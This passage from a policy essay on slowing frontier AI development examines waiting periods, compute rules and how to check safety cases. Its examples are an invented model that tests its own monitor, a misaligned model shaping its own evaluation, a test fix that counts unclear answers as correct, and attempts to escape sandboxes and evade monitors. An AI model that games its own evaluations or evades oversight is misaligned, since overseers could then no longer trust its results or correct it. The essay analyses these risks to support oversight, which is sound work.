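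A second option is a waiting period much longer than Amodei's. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The group would ideally make exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Auditors would still have to decide whether a model was doing AI research, which the group thinks is feasible after some trial and error.

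If the nine-month rule had no exceptions, a developer could support its safety claims only with research done by people or by a model at least nine months old. The public would probably have had access to that model before the developer used it for AI research, whereas now the developer's use comes first. Many outsiders would then know the model's habits, and someone might already have noticed the tendency in A's phrasing that spoiled the test of its monitor. But the rule would not require anyone to look for such tendencies, and an old model can design a bad test as easily as a new one and might do so more often.

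The group also points out that the effect of this rule depends on how fast AI is improving. If models improve little in nine months, companies lose little by using the older one. If models improve enormously in that time, the rule slows research a great deal, which is when a slowdown is most useful. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will be rapid might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow research only slightly.

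The alternative is to regulate computing power. Companies would have to use at least 70% of it for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with extensive access would check these percentages. A company could try to get around the 70% requirement by having a customer generate training data and sell it back, so the group would also ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what customers do with their models.

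The group would make companies publish the work they do with their safety compute, so that nobody has to decide whether each project is really about safety. If a company secretly used that compute to make its models more capable, it would pay for all of it and then have to publish the code and results, which would benefit its competitors for free. The company therefore has little reason to do this, and an auditor needs to check only that it has published the work.

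Requiring companies to publish everything could make the research less useful, because they would keep their best algorithms and real production code out of their safety experiments, and the results might not apply to the models they actually run. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask the auditors for further exceptions. The auditors would see the full records and make sure any capability progress was made public. The share would start at about 5%, low enough that it would not matter much if a company spent all of it on capabilities, and would rise to 25% once the arrangement seemed to work.

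Even then, safety and capability research would not be fully separate. In its modelling, the group assumes that safety research on 25% of the compute would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used directly for capability research. Total capability research would then be equivalent to using 10% of the compute, double what the rule appears to allow.

Publication would also help with validation, although the group proposes it for a different purpose. Outsiders could have read A's 200 transcripts, if they had been published, and written their own. The draft validation clause would require the developer to wait until somebody had done so, whereas a publication rule would only require the transcripts to be public.

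The last option is a cap on the risk itself. Several outside organisations, each with an employee's access to a company, would estimate how likely the company was to cause an existential catastrophe over some period, such as the next month. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit. The group's example is 1% a month, which is very high, and which the group itself contrasts with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe:

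1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42

AI Futures Project chose this limit because the risk is higher without regulation in its illustrative figures, which give a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take over if development goes ahead at full speed. It considers a cap the best option in principle, because a company could lower its assessed risk by using a safer but less efficient design or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. It also warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a government could abuse such a subjective standard.

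Of the four options, only the cap makes what a company may do depend on the quality of the safety evidence. An assessor who accepted the 95% figure for A's monitor would estimate a lower risk than one who had tested the monitor on new transcripts, so the cap would need validation to work. A company can comply with a nine-month wait or a 70% share even if its safety research is poor.

The group is most confident that strict limits should begin around when companies would rather lose all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would already be useful, but all favour trying moderate ones now.

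### Too short or too harmful

Some critics think Amodei's wait would barely slow AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates its effect using AI Futures Project's latest model of how quickly AI might go from automating research to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because each new generation of AI models has to wait again. It is still short because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that pacing might buy "an extra year or two".

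These figures depend on a model of events that have not happened, and another model might give different ones. But the reason behind them does not depend on the model's details. A rule that bars only the newest AI model still lets the developer use the previous one, so research slows only by the difference between the two for as long as the wait lasts. A wait would slow research much more only if it were long enough for that difference to become large, as it might under the nine-month rule.

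Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, also considers the proposed periods too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he says Amodei opposes full recursive self-improvement, in which no humans take part, but would let the industry get dangerously close to it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

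Other critics think the wait would do harm. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure, the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could stop it. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules in their own favour.

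His first point applies mainly to the agency's power to extend the wait. A fixed wait treats every company alike and leaves officials little to decide, but an agency that can extend it could do so for a company the government dislikes. AI Futures Project has a similar worry about its cap on risk, and says fixed compute shares are safer in this respect because corruption is easier to spot when the rule is simple. His second point is weaker here, at least for small companies, since the proposed wait would not apply to them unless they reached the frontier.

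Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, had objected to Anthropic's conduct some months earlier. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should have access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and no company could use its lead to get further ahead. He meant the suggestion as a test of whether companies that claim to want a slowdown are serious. Howard himself does not want to slow self-improvement and would prefer to open it to as many people as possible.

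His rule would spread power more evenly than Amodei's, but it would not stop frontier progress for long. The second-placed company could use the top model to overtake the first. The restriction would then pass to the new leader, and the old leader could use the new leader's model to catch up. The leader could also continue research with its second-best model, as in Gould and Bostock's calculation.

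How much a developer loses by waiting also depends on whether its competitors wait. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continued at full speed and nothing else changed, a delay of 126 days would use up more than two-thirds of a six-month lead. People who fear losing the lead may therefore see such a delay as dangerous, even if it seems trivial to those who want another year or two for safety research. AI Futures Project replies that Chinese developers make much of their progress by copying American models and methods, so slower American progress would slow them as well. It estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

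### Waiting for a date or for a result

A short wait could still be useful if people used the time to check safety claims. How much they could check would depend on the number of claims and the speed of the validators. Suppose, with invented figures, that B's safety case has 40 essential claims, all AI-produced, and that validators can check five a week. A 14-day wait would be long enough to check ten claims. Checking all 40 would take eight weeks, or 56 days, so a 60-day wait would be just long enough and a 90-day wait would leave about a month to spare.

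If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false and validators catch 80% of false claims, as guessed earlier, replacing the rejected claims would add about two days to the checking.

| Days of checking | Claims checked | Chance that all 40 are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 28 | 20 | 0.29 |
| 42 | 30 | 0.44 |
| 56 | 40 | 0.66 |

Checking a quarter of the claims gives much less than a quarter of the improvement, because any one of the remaining 30 could still be false. The first ten checks raise the chance by 0.06, compared with 0.22 for the last ten. Validators could do better by starting with the most doubtful claims, but a developer that resumed work after 14 days would still be relying mostly on unchecked claims.

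Checking five claims a week is also optimistic when the claims are difficult. Apollo Research's work for OpenAI took six person-months per claim, and at that rate, checking five a week would occupy about 130 people. Apollo's team could not finish even its four claims within 90 days.

A wait that ended when validation was complete would adjust to all of this. If A's successor produced 80 essential claims, the same validators would need 112 days. A fixed wait doesn't change with the amount there is to check, so it is also too long for a developer whose three essential claims pass within a week.

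OpenAI has proposed something closer to a wait for a result than a fixed waiting period. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to limit how far AI may surpass human intelligence and to require safeguards before AI systems cross each successive threshold. However much time had passed, someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough.

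Westover (2026) criticises that judgement in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on AI Futures Project's own blog. He considers a system in which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. He objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects that companies would probably carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". He adds that stopping only when a model looks dangerous is like braking only at the edge of a cliff, since the brakes may work more slowly than the driver thought.

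In its August proposals, the blog had called a well-run cap on risk the ideal but warned that it would take time to prepare and be hard to run competently, so the two posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Westover's objection is strong against any rule that ends the wait when an auditor accepts the whole argument. It is weaker against a rule about particular measurements, such as the monitor's 95%, which an outside team can test without any theory of what makes an advanced model safe.

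A developer or a legislature could combine the two kinds of wait. Work would stop for a fixed minimum period, even if validators approved everything sooner, and would stay stopped until they had finished. The minimum would guard against validators who approve too easily, and requiring them to finish would guard against a fixed period that is too short. Amodei's proposal already includes an agency with the power to extend the wait, so a law could make unfinished validation a ground for extension. The law would also have to delay the decision to train the next model, because Amodei's wait restricts only what the newest model may work on. To tell whether validation was finished, the agency would need to know which claims were essential, which the developer knows but the agency currently does not.

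## Tracing which research a scaling decision rested on

An agency could ask the developer to list its essential claims, but would then depend on the developer's own account. The developer has a reason to keep the list short, since each AI-produced claim on it could delay the next model. Even an honest developer might get the list wrong, because several people usually take part in a scaling decision, different evidence may persuade each of them, and they may remember their reasons differently a few months later.

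Whether a developer relied on a claim depends on what the developer would have decided without it, which nobody can observe. But if the developer writes down its whole argument before deciding and cannot change it afterwards, an outsider can remove the claim and check whether the rest still justifies the decision. This shows whether the written argument depends on the claim, though not what the leaders were thinking.

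Brundage, Avin and colleagues made a related proposal for AI in general in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wanted developers to make claims that outsiders can check, and recommended standards for audit trails, which are records of how people built and used a system.

### A record in five steps

For a scaling decision, the record could work like this:

1. Before the decision, the developer fixes the text of the safety case.
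2. It links each claim to the evidence for it.
3. It labels each piece of evidence with the person or model version that produced it, and with whether anyone has validated it.
4. It keeps logs that back up the labels.
5. An auditor removes each AI-produced claim in turn and checks whether the argument still meets its standard.

Developers have partly tried writing safety cases in advance, linking claims to evidence, and keeping logs. The labels, the removal test, and a record combining all five steps are proposals.

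OpenAI has come closest to fixing a safety case in advance, through its training guidelines and the safety reviews it now requires between stages. But a developer can still change a document after the decision, so outsiders also need a way to verify the text. The text should state the standard the argument has to meet, such as a maximum risk. Otherwise the developer could relax the standard once it knew the results.

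Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins and colleagues describe. Engineers in those industries normally link claims to evidence, typically by breaking a broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on a test or an analysis. METR has similarly linked its own conclusions about Anthropic to evidence. In its review of Anthropic's pilot report on whether the company's models might sabotage its work, METR (2025) listed the internal evidence it had seen, such as sample data from alignment tests. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers also tried to mark every conclusion that drew on evidence the public could not see. These disclosures show what METR relied on, but not what Anthropic's leaders relied on.

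The labels need to be more precise than a model's name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes tests of several "snapshots", versions of the model saved at different points in training. Many of the dangerous-capability results come from whichever snapshot scored highest, which may not be the one customers use. A label should also record which part of the work the model did, such as writing test transcripts or analysing the answers.

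The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends keeping transcripts of its agents' work in "write-once" storage, where nobody can edit them later. OpenAI wants to be able to investigate incidents reliably, but the transcripts could also show that model A, rather than a member of staff, wrote the 200 test cases for its monitor.

The log would be far too long for anyone to read in full. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Reading a billion decisions at one a minute, day and night, would take about 1,900 years. But an auditor who wants to know who wrote 200 particular transcripts needs only the log entries in which those files first appeared. If each label points to its log entries, the auditor can check a few labels without reading most of the log.

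### Removing one claim at a time

Suppose the invented developer keeps such a record for the decision to train B. Its safety case has to show a risk of less than 2% that B will do serious harm before anyone can stop it. (This limit is illustrative, and a real one should be much lower.) B can do such harm only if it attempts something seriously harmful, the attempt gets out of the sandbox (the closed environment in which B runs), and the monitor misses it. The developer has one piece of evidence about each of these three steps.

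Staff audited A's behaviour and estimated at most a 25% chance that B would make such an attempt. They also attacked the sandbox, and 25% of the attacks got out. An outside security firm repeated that test with its own attacks and got the same result. Finally, A's 200 transcripts suggest that the monitor misses 5% of attempts. The risk is then

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31%

To remove a claim, the auditor assumes the worst about whatever the claim covered. Without the audit, the auditor assumes that B is certain to attempt harm. Without the sandbox test, the auditor assumes that every attempt escapes the sandbox, and without the monitor test, that the monitor catches nothing.

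| Evidence | Claim | Who produced it | Validated? | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of A | B attempts serious harm with at most 25% probability | Staff | No | 1.25% |
| Attacks on the sandbox | 25% of attempts get out | Staff | Yes | 1.25% |
| 200 transcripts | The monitor misses 5% of attempts | Model A | No | 6.25% |

Only removing the monitor claim raises the risk above 2%, so it is the one essential claim. AI produced it and nobody has validated it, so under the validation condition, training has to wait.

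The validator could also use this calculation to set a pass mark before testing. With the other two figures unchanged, the risk stays within the limit as long as the monitor misses no more than 32% of attempts (0.02 / 0.0625). The monitor therefore has to catch at least 68%, well below the 95% that A reported. The outside team's result of 59% fails, since it implies a risk of about 2.6%.

The developer might respond by strengthening the sandbox until only 15% of attacks get out. At a catch rate of 59%, the risk would then be about 1.5%, which is acceptable. But removing any of the three claims would now take the risk above 2%. A claim can become essential because of a change elsewhere in the argument, so the auditor has to repeat the test for every new version.

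Multiplying the three figures assumes that the attempts that escape the sandbox are no harder for the monitor to catch than the others. But a model capable enough to escape might also be capable enough to avoid the monitor. This would matter little in the original safety case, where the risk would be at most 1.25% even if every attempt that the monitor missed also escaped. In the revised case, the risk could reach 3.75% if every attempt that escaped also evaded the monitor. The revised case therefore depends on independence, but nobody tested that assumption or wrote it down, so an auditor who tested only the listed claims would overlook it.

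Few real safety cases are this numerical, so the auditor usually has to judge whether the remaining argument is good enough. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4.6 is a useful example because the company was open about its reasons. It had to decide whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic said the model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level where the threshold was no longer easy to rule out. The company ruled it out mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed the model could do such a job with current or near-future tools.

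Without the impressions and the survey, the benchmarks alone could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. But this would have made little practical difference. A model above the threshold needed a certain level of security, which Anthropic was already applying, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals. Anthropic had promised to write a report of that standard anyway, so that its compliance would not depend on such subjective judgements. The survey was therefore essential to the finding about the threshold, but perhaps not to the decision to release the model. An auditor has to specify whether a claim is essential to the finding, the decision or both.

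A validation condition limited to AI-produced evidence would not have covered this case, because the survey and the impressions came from people.

### What a hash can prove

The removal test doesn't work if the developer can rewrite the safety case after the decision. One safeguard is a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. In practice, nobody can reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or create another file that has the same one.

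The day before its leaders meet, the developer would publish a hash of B's safety case. The public would see only a string of meaningless characters, so the developer would not reveal any secrets. A year later, it could give the document to an auditor, who would calculate the hash again. If the two hashes matched, this exact document existed by the day the developer published the hash.

Publishing a document's hash does not prove that anyone read the document, agreed with it or relied on it, or that it was the only one. A developer could write one safety case that depended on the monitor and another that did not, publish both hashes among hundreds of others, and later show the auditor whichever was more convenient. To prevent this, the developer could file a single hash for each decision with an outside body, along with the decision's name. The leaders could also sign that hash when they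 approve the run. Their signatures would show which version they approved, but not which parts of it persuaded them.

Hashes can protect logs as well. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes a small open-source program that records each action of an AI agent on its own line, along with a hash of the previous line. If someone edits an old line, the hashes after it no longer match. But someone with full control of the file can delete a whole day and recalculate the hashes that follow, so the shortened log looks consistent. The solution is for an outside witness to regularly store the number of lines and the latest hash. If the developer then removes a line, the log will no longer match the witness's records.

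A witness could not help with actions the program never recorded. If a researcher copied A's transcripts into a new file and put her own name on them, that also might not appear in the log. Brian Kuan, who wrote the program, told Help Net Security that its early adopters are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

Someone also has to confirm which model did the work. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, raises this problem for safety cases in general in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026). Tang writes that outsiders may have the same testing tools as the developer, but they cannot confirm that the developer tested the system people actually use, or that a transcript is complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose makers now often publish a hash of each component.

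Special hardware might help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* describes an open specification that uses a chip's security features to help record the software an agent ran, the policies that applied and the tools it used. If A's work had left such a record, the developer could not later claim that another model had done it. The specification dates from June 2026, and its existence is not evidence that any AI developer uses it for safety cases. The record also would not show whether A's transcripts were a good test.

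### Arguments written after the decision

A safety argument can be accurate but come too late to influence the decision. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic stated that it had prepared a report on sabotage risk and would publish it shortly after the launch. Anthropic published the *Sabotage Risk Report* on 10 February. METR (2026) reviewed a version dated 11 February and later one dated 3 March, and published its reviews on 12 March.

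This does not show that Anthropic made up its reasons afterwards, since it had written a report before the launch, and the later changes may have improved that report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judged that the March version generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places. But outsiders cannot tell how the public report differed from whatever the leaders had read when they approved the release. A hash published on launch day would have let METR check this.

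Developers should be allowed to revise their safety cases. Anthropic revised its 2025 pilot report over several rounds with METR and an internal team. Both reviewers ultimately agreed with its assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence, and Anthropic changed its ideas about how sabotage might happen as a result. The developer should therefore keep the version behind the decision unchanged and give each later version its own date and hash.

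The system card has a basic form of this, a list of changes. On 10 February, for example, Anthropic corrected its description of a promise about models above a certain capability, changing "all future models" to "all future frontier models" to match the promise's original wording. In March it lowered a web-search test score from 83.97% to 83.73% because a better cheating detector had found three more unintended solutions. If Anthropic had also published a hash of each version, readers could have detected a change that was missing from the list.

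But a hash only fixes the date of the document, and the real decision may have come before the formal one. Suppose the invented developer rented the chips for B in January, promised investors a release date in February and asked its safety team for a safety case in March. The team could finish the case and publish its hash before the leaders met to approve the run, even though everyone already knew what they would decide. An auditor could look for such earlier commitments. The developer could also publish a hash of its standard, such as the 2% limit, before anyone started on the evidence. It would still be under pressure to approve the run, but it could not lower the standard to fit the results.

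### Citing one claim and trusting another

The leaders may also have had reasons that the safety case does not mention. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company's leaders can overrule its internal safety group, in which case the group's written advice cannot explain their decision. Even when they follow the advice, they may do so for other reasons.

Suppose the invented developer wants to avoid waiting for validation. It leaves the monitor out of the safety case and claims instead that B has only a 10% chance of attempting serious harm and that 15% of attempts would escape the sandbox. This puts the risk at 1.5%, below the limit, and the safety case includes no AI-produced evidence. But the staff had lowered the first estimate from 25% to 10% because A's 95% result reassured them. The leaders also thought about little besides that result when they approved the run,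 yet no label in the record mentions A.

Although the removal test cannot reveal any of this, it requires the developer to make an argument that works without the monitor, and someone can check that argument. A validator should reject the 10% estimate if it has no support of its own. If the estimate is well supported, the leaders' private faith in the monitor matters much less, because the run would be acceptable anyway. This protection works only if somebody checks human-produced claims too, which is another reason for the condition to cover every essential claim.

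It would still help to know what the leaders believed. An interviewer could ask each of them separately, before the validation result arrives, what they would do if the monitor caught 90%, 70% or 50% of attempts. A leader who would approve the run in every case is not relying on the monitor. Leaders could lie, but an auditor could compare their answers with what they do when claims fail. After ten decisions in which no failed claim delayed a run, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that the safety cases mattered.

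Employees may also be able to provide evidence. AI Futures Project suggests that interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to verify how companies use their computing power, if the penalties are harsh. Employees who attended the meetings about a scaling decision could similarly tell an investigator whether the group discussed the safety case or treated it as a formality. Their accounts would be weaker evidence than a log of computing power, since people can sincerely disagree about why a group made a decision.

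The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to publish how they review risk assessments when they decide to use a model internally, according to *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues. Knowing the general procedure would help an investigator work out whom to ask, but it would not identify the claims behind a particular decision.

### Missing results

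Every label and hash in the record could be correct while the most important result is absent. Suppose the monitor really catches 80% of deceptive transcripts, and A tests it on 20 of them. It has about a 7% chance of catching 19 or more, and so of appearing to be at least 95% accurate. If A runs ten such tests with fresh transcripts and reports only the best, the chance of a score that high is

1 − 0.931¹⁰ ≈ 0.51

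A reader who sees one test would draw a very different conclusion from a reader who sees ten. The removal test cannot detect omitted results, because an auditor cannot remove a result that the argument never included. The auditor has to search the logs for other results on the same question and add them to the argument. A complete log matters most for this search, so a witness should record the number of entries from the beginning.

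The search would be easier if the developer registered each important test before running it, with a description of the test and a rule for reporting the result. Chen and colleagues' agents had to do something similar. The developer would then have to explain any test that appeared in the register but not in the safety case. It could still run unregistered trials first and register only tests it expected to pass, so the register would not replace the logs.

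Developers publish some unfavourable findings. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set rules for which kinds of unexpected model behaviour the company would disclose, and six reports on behaviour from the previous six months accompanied it. Such rules are valuable because they make it harder to leave out individual embarrassing cases. But the framework is voluntary, and outsiders do not know how many other findings OpenAI considered. The framework also covers incidents rather than the evidence behind a given training run. An auditor could use it to check whether a developer's safety case includes every reported incident relevant to its claims.

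Outsiders who have seen an unfavourable result may also be unable to publish it, because the developer may have the right to redact evidence. Anthropic had this right for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### When a model helps to test itself

In the invented case, A's part in the evidence is easy to see because it wrote the test transcripts. In practice, a model's contribution may be spread across the code behind many tests. Anthropic confirms that this happened with Claude Opus 4.6, which its staff used extensively under time pressure to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse the results and fix problems. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such an opportunity to influence how its own capabilities are measured. It also warned that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they do not fully understand.

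Anthropic did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second argument is weaker because some of the evidence may have come from tests that the model had helped to repair. Outside organisations, including the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, also tested the model, and this problem affects their results less if they used their own code.

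A test can also give a misleading result without sabotage or lying. A model that has to get a broken test running before a deadline may make the test easier. Suppose the program that scores A's monitor crashes whenever the monitor's answer is unclear. A could fix the crash by counting unclear answers as correct. The test would run, the score would rise, and a tired engineer might approve the change.

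A strict removal test works badly here. If A had repaired the code behind all three pieces of evidence in B's safety case, an auditor would have to remove all three, leaving no argument. As developers use AI for more of their programming, almost every safety case would fail this way. A better approach is to label the code separately. A validator could then write a new scoring program without A's help, run a sample of the old answers through it and compare the scores. If the scores matched, the auditor could keep the evidence; otherwise, every result that had passed through A's code would be in doubt, however many people had worked on the tests themselves.

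A model might also help to write the safety case. Nothing confirms that this happened with Opus 4.6's risk report, but a developer that uses AI for most of its writing will be tempted to do this. The main danger is that the draft leaves something out. If A wrote that the monitor "catches 95% of deceptive behaviour" without mentioning that all the transcripts were its own, each sentence could match a logged result and the argument would still mislead. Removing claims one by one would not expose the omission. Somebody would have to review the evidence before reading A's draft, and then compare the two. Whoever writes the dissenting report in OpenAI's guidelines could do this, provided that the same model did not write the dissent.

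Even measuring how much work AI does may depend on AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that rates the company's AI research tasks from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. At AL4 the model "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

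According to Mint, the company used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A model might give Claude credit for a project that people had steered in unrecorded conversations, or miss work that Claude did before anyone wrote about it. If the same bias affected both months, the large increase would be more trustworthy than the 26% figure. The index covers AI research as a whole and cannot be used to identify who produced the evidence for one safety case.

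A developer that labelled each piece of evidence would probably want a model to write the labels, because there would be so many. People could check a random sample against the logs. If they checked 300 labels and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels were wrong (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That would be good enough for the minor evidence. People would need to check every label on the essential claims, because one wrong label there could let an unvalidated result through, but there should be few enough of these to check by hand.

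## What outside evaluators can see inside a developer

Labels on the evidence help outsiders only if someone they trust can inspect the labels and logs and talk to the people who produced them. Some statutes and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provide for audits, but evaluators have so far had the deepest access at developers that chose to let them in. If a developer adopted a validation condition, embedded evaluators would probably check whether it had been met.

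### The promises of September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a three-step plan for slowing AI development and commits Anthropic to taking the first step on its own. The later steps need other companies and governments to cooperate. In the first step, each leading company hosts a team of embedded evaluators from an organisation such as METR. The evaluators verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and considers this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

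Checking a validation condition would fit this job, since the evaluators already verify commitments. But the job, as Amodei summarizes it, does not include the power to delay anything. If an evaluator learned that only A's own transcripts supported the monitor, the evaluator could report this, but the developer could still start training B that day. Amodei does want companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he presents this as the aim of the whole plan, not as a rule for particular decisions.

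OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match the commitment. Six METR staff have reportedly had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is more limited, covering four claims over four months. METR's *Updates* for October describe how OpenAI also let one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend three weeks trying to get past the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A developer would want to know about such vulnerabilities before relying on a monitor like this to justify a training run.

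### Eleven weeks of data from Anthropic

The most detailed public account of what evaluators see is METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes this work as separate from that of the embedded evaluators. It concerned the speed of capability research rather than the evidence behind safety claims, but METR needed the same kinds of access that checking a developer's reliance on AI-produced safety research would require.

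METR got much more information for this review than for earlier ones, when it had worked from existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. According to passages that thezvi quotes, Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting data and doing analysis for METR. Their help was probably indispensable, but it means METR depended partly on the company to find the evidence.

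The 1.9-fold speed-up METR found (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. After also considering other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR is much less certain of its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes are additive, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR considered staff polls, in which people claimed to be 12 times as productive, very weak evidence for this estimate, because people answered with little effort and a faster researcher does not speed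 up the whole company by the same amount. The index also has weaknesses, since it measures tasks whose results are easy to verify and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR estimated a higher acceleration than the 1.7 in the system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. With only the public models, thezvi points out, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The Indian Express lists three of the unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Such models matter for any rule about internal use because outsiders cannot check whether a developer waited before using a model they don't know exists.

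METR also criticized parts of Anthropic's published risk reports. On the same day, it released a review of part of the August report after reading both the public version and a private one. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In May, METR (2026) had judged that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. That section cited a staff survey, which METR thought was poor evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, questions and framing. For the May review, METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

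These two reviews are closer to validation than the headline figure is, because in each one an outsider tested a specific claim and found it inadequate. In both cases the public learned this after Anthropic had published the report. A validation condition would have required the developer to get the review before relying on the claim.

### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages to redact. In a summary quoted by thezvi, METR wrote that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative." METR could still publish its general conclusions about risk. According to a German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, it could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right to include a table of the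 evidence it could and could not discuss.

McCandlish says the redactions are there because the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and because publishing them might show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. The second reason is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same redactions protect its lead. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies to which passage.

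METR accepts that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Much of the hidden evidence allowed several interpretations, and METR's own staff disagreed about it, so another evaluator might have read it differently. One remedy is for somebody independent to judge the redactions, as METR (2026) did for the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, when it read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. Another is to let more people see everything. thezvi wants Congress to obtain the full November report, by subpoena if necessary. A developer could also agree to lift each redaction after a year or two, when the methods it protects would be out of date.

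Secrecy should be less of an obstacle to checking a validation condition. To explain why Anthropic's research had accelerated, METR would have had to reveal how Anthropic does research. An evaluator who checked the decision to train B could report that it rested on three essential claims, one of which an AI system had produced and nobody had validated. This would tell competitors almost nothing about B, so the developer would have no good reason to redact it.

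Outside evaluators can leak a developer's secrets if they are hacked. In its August *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. An organisation with access to several developers would be an attractive target, which is a reason to let evaluators read the most sensitive files only on the developer's own machines.

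### Terms of access and claims to test

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about what would make such evaluations credible. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators control what they publish. No AI company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them or makes any payment depend on their findings.
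2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board.
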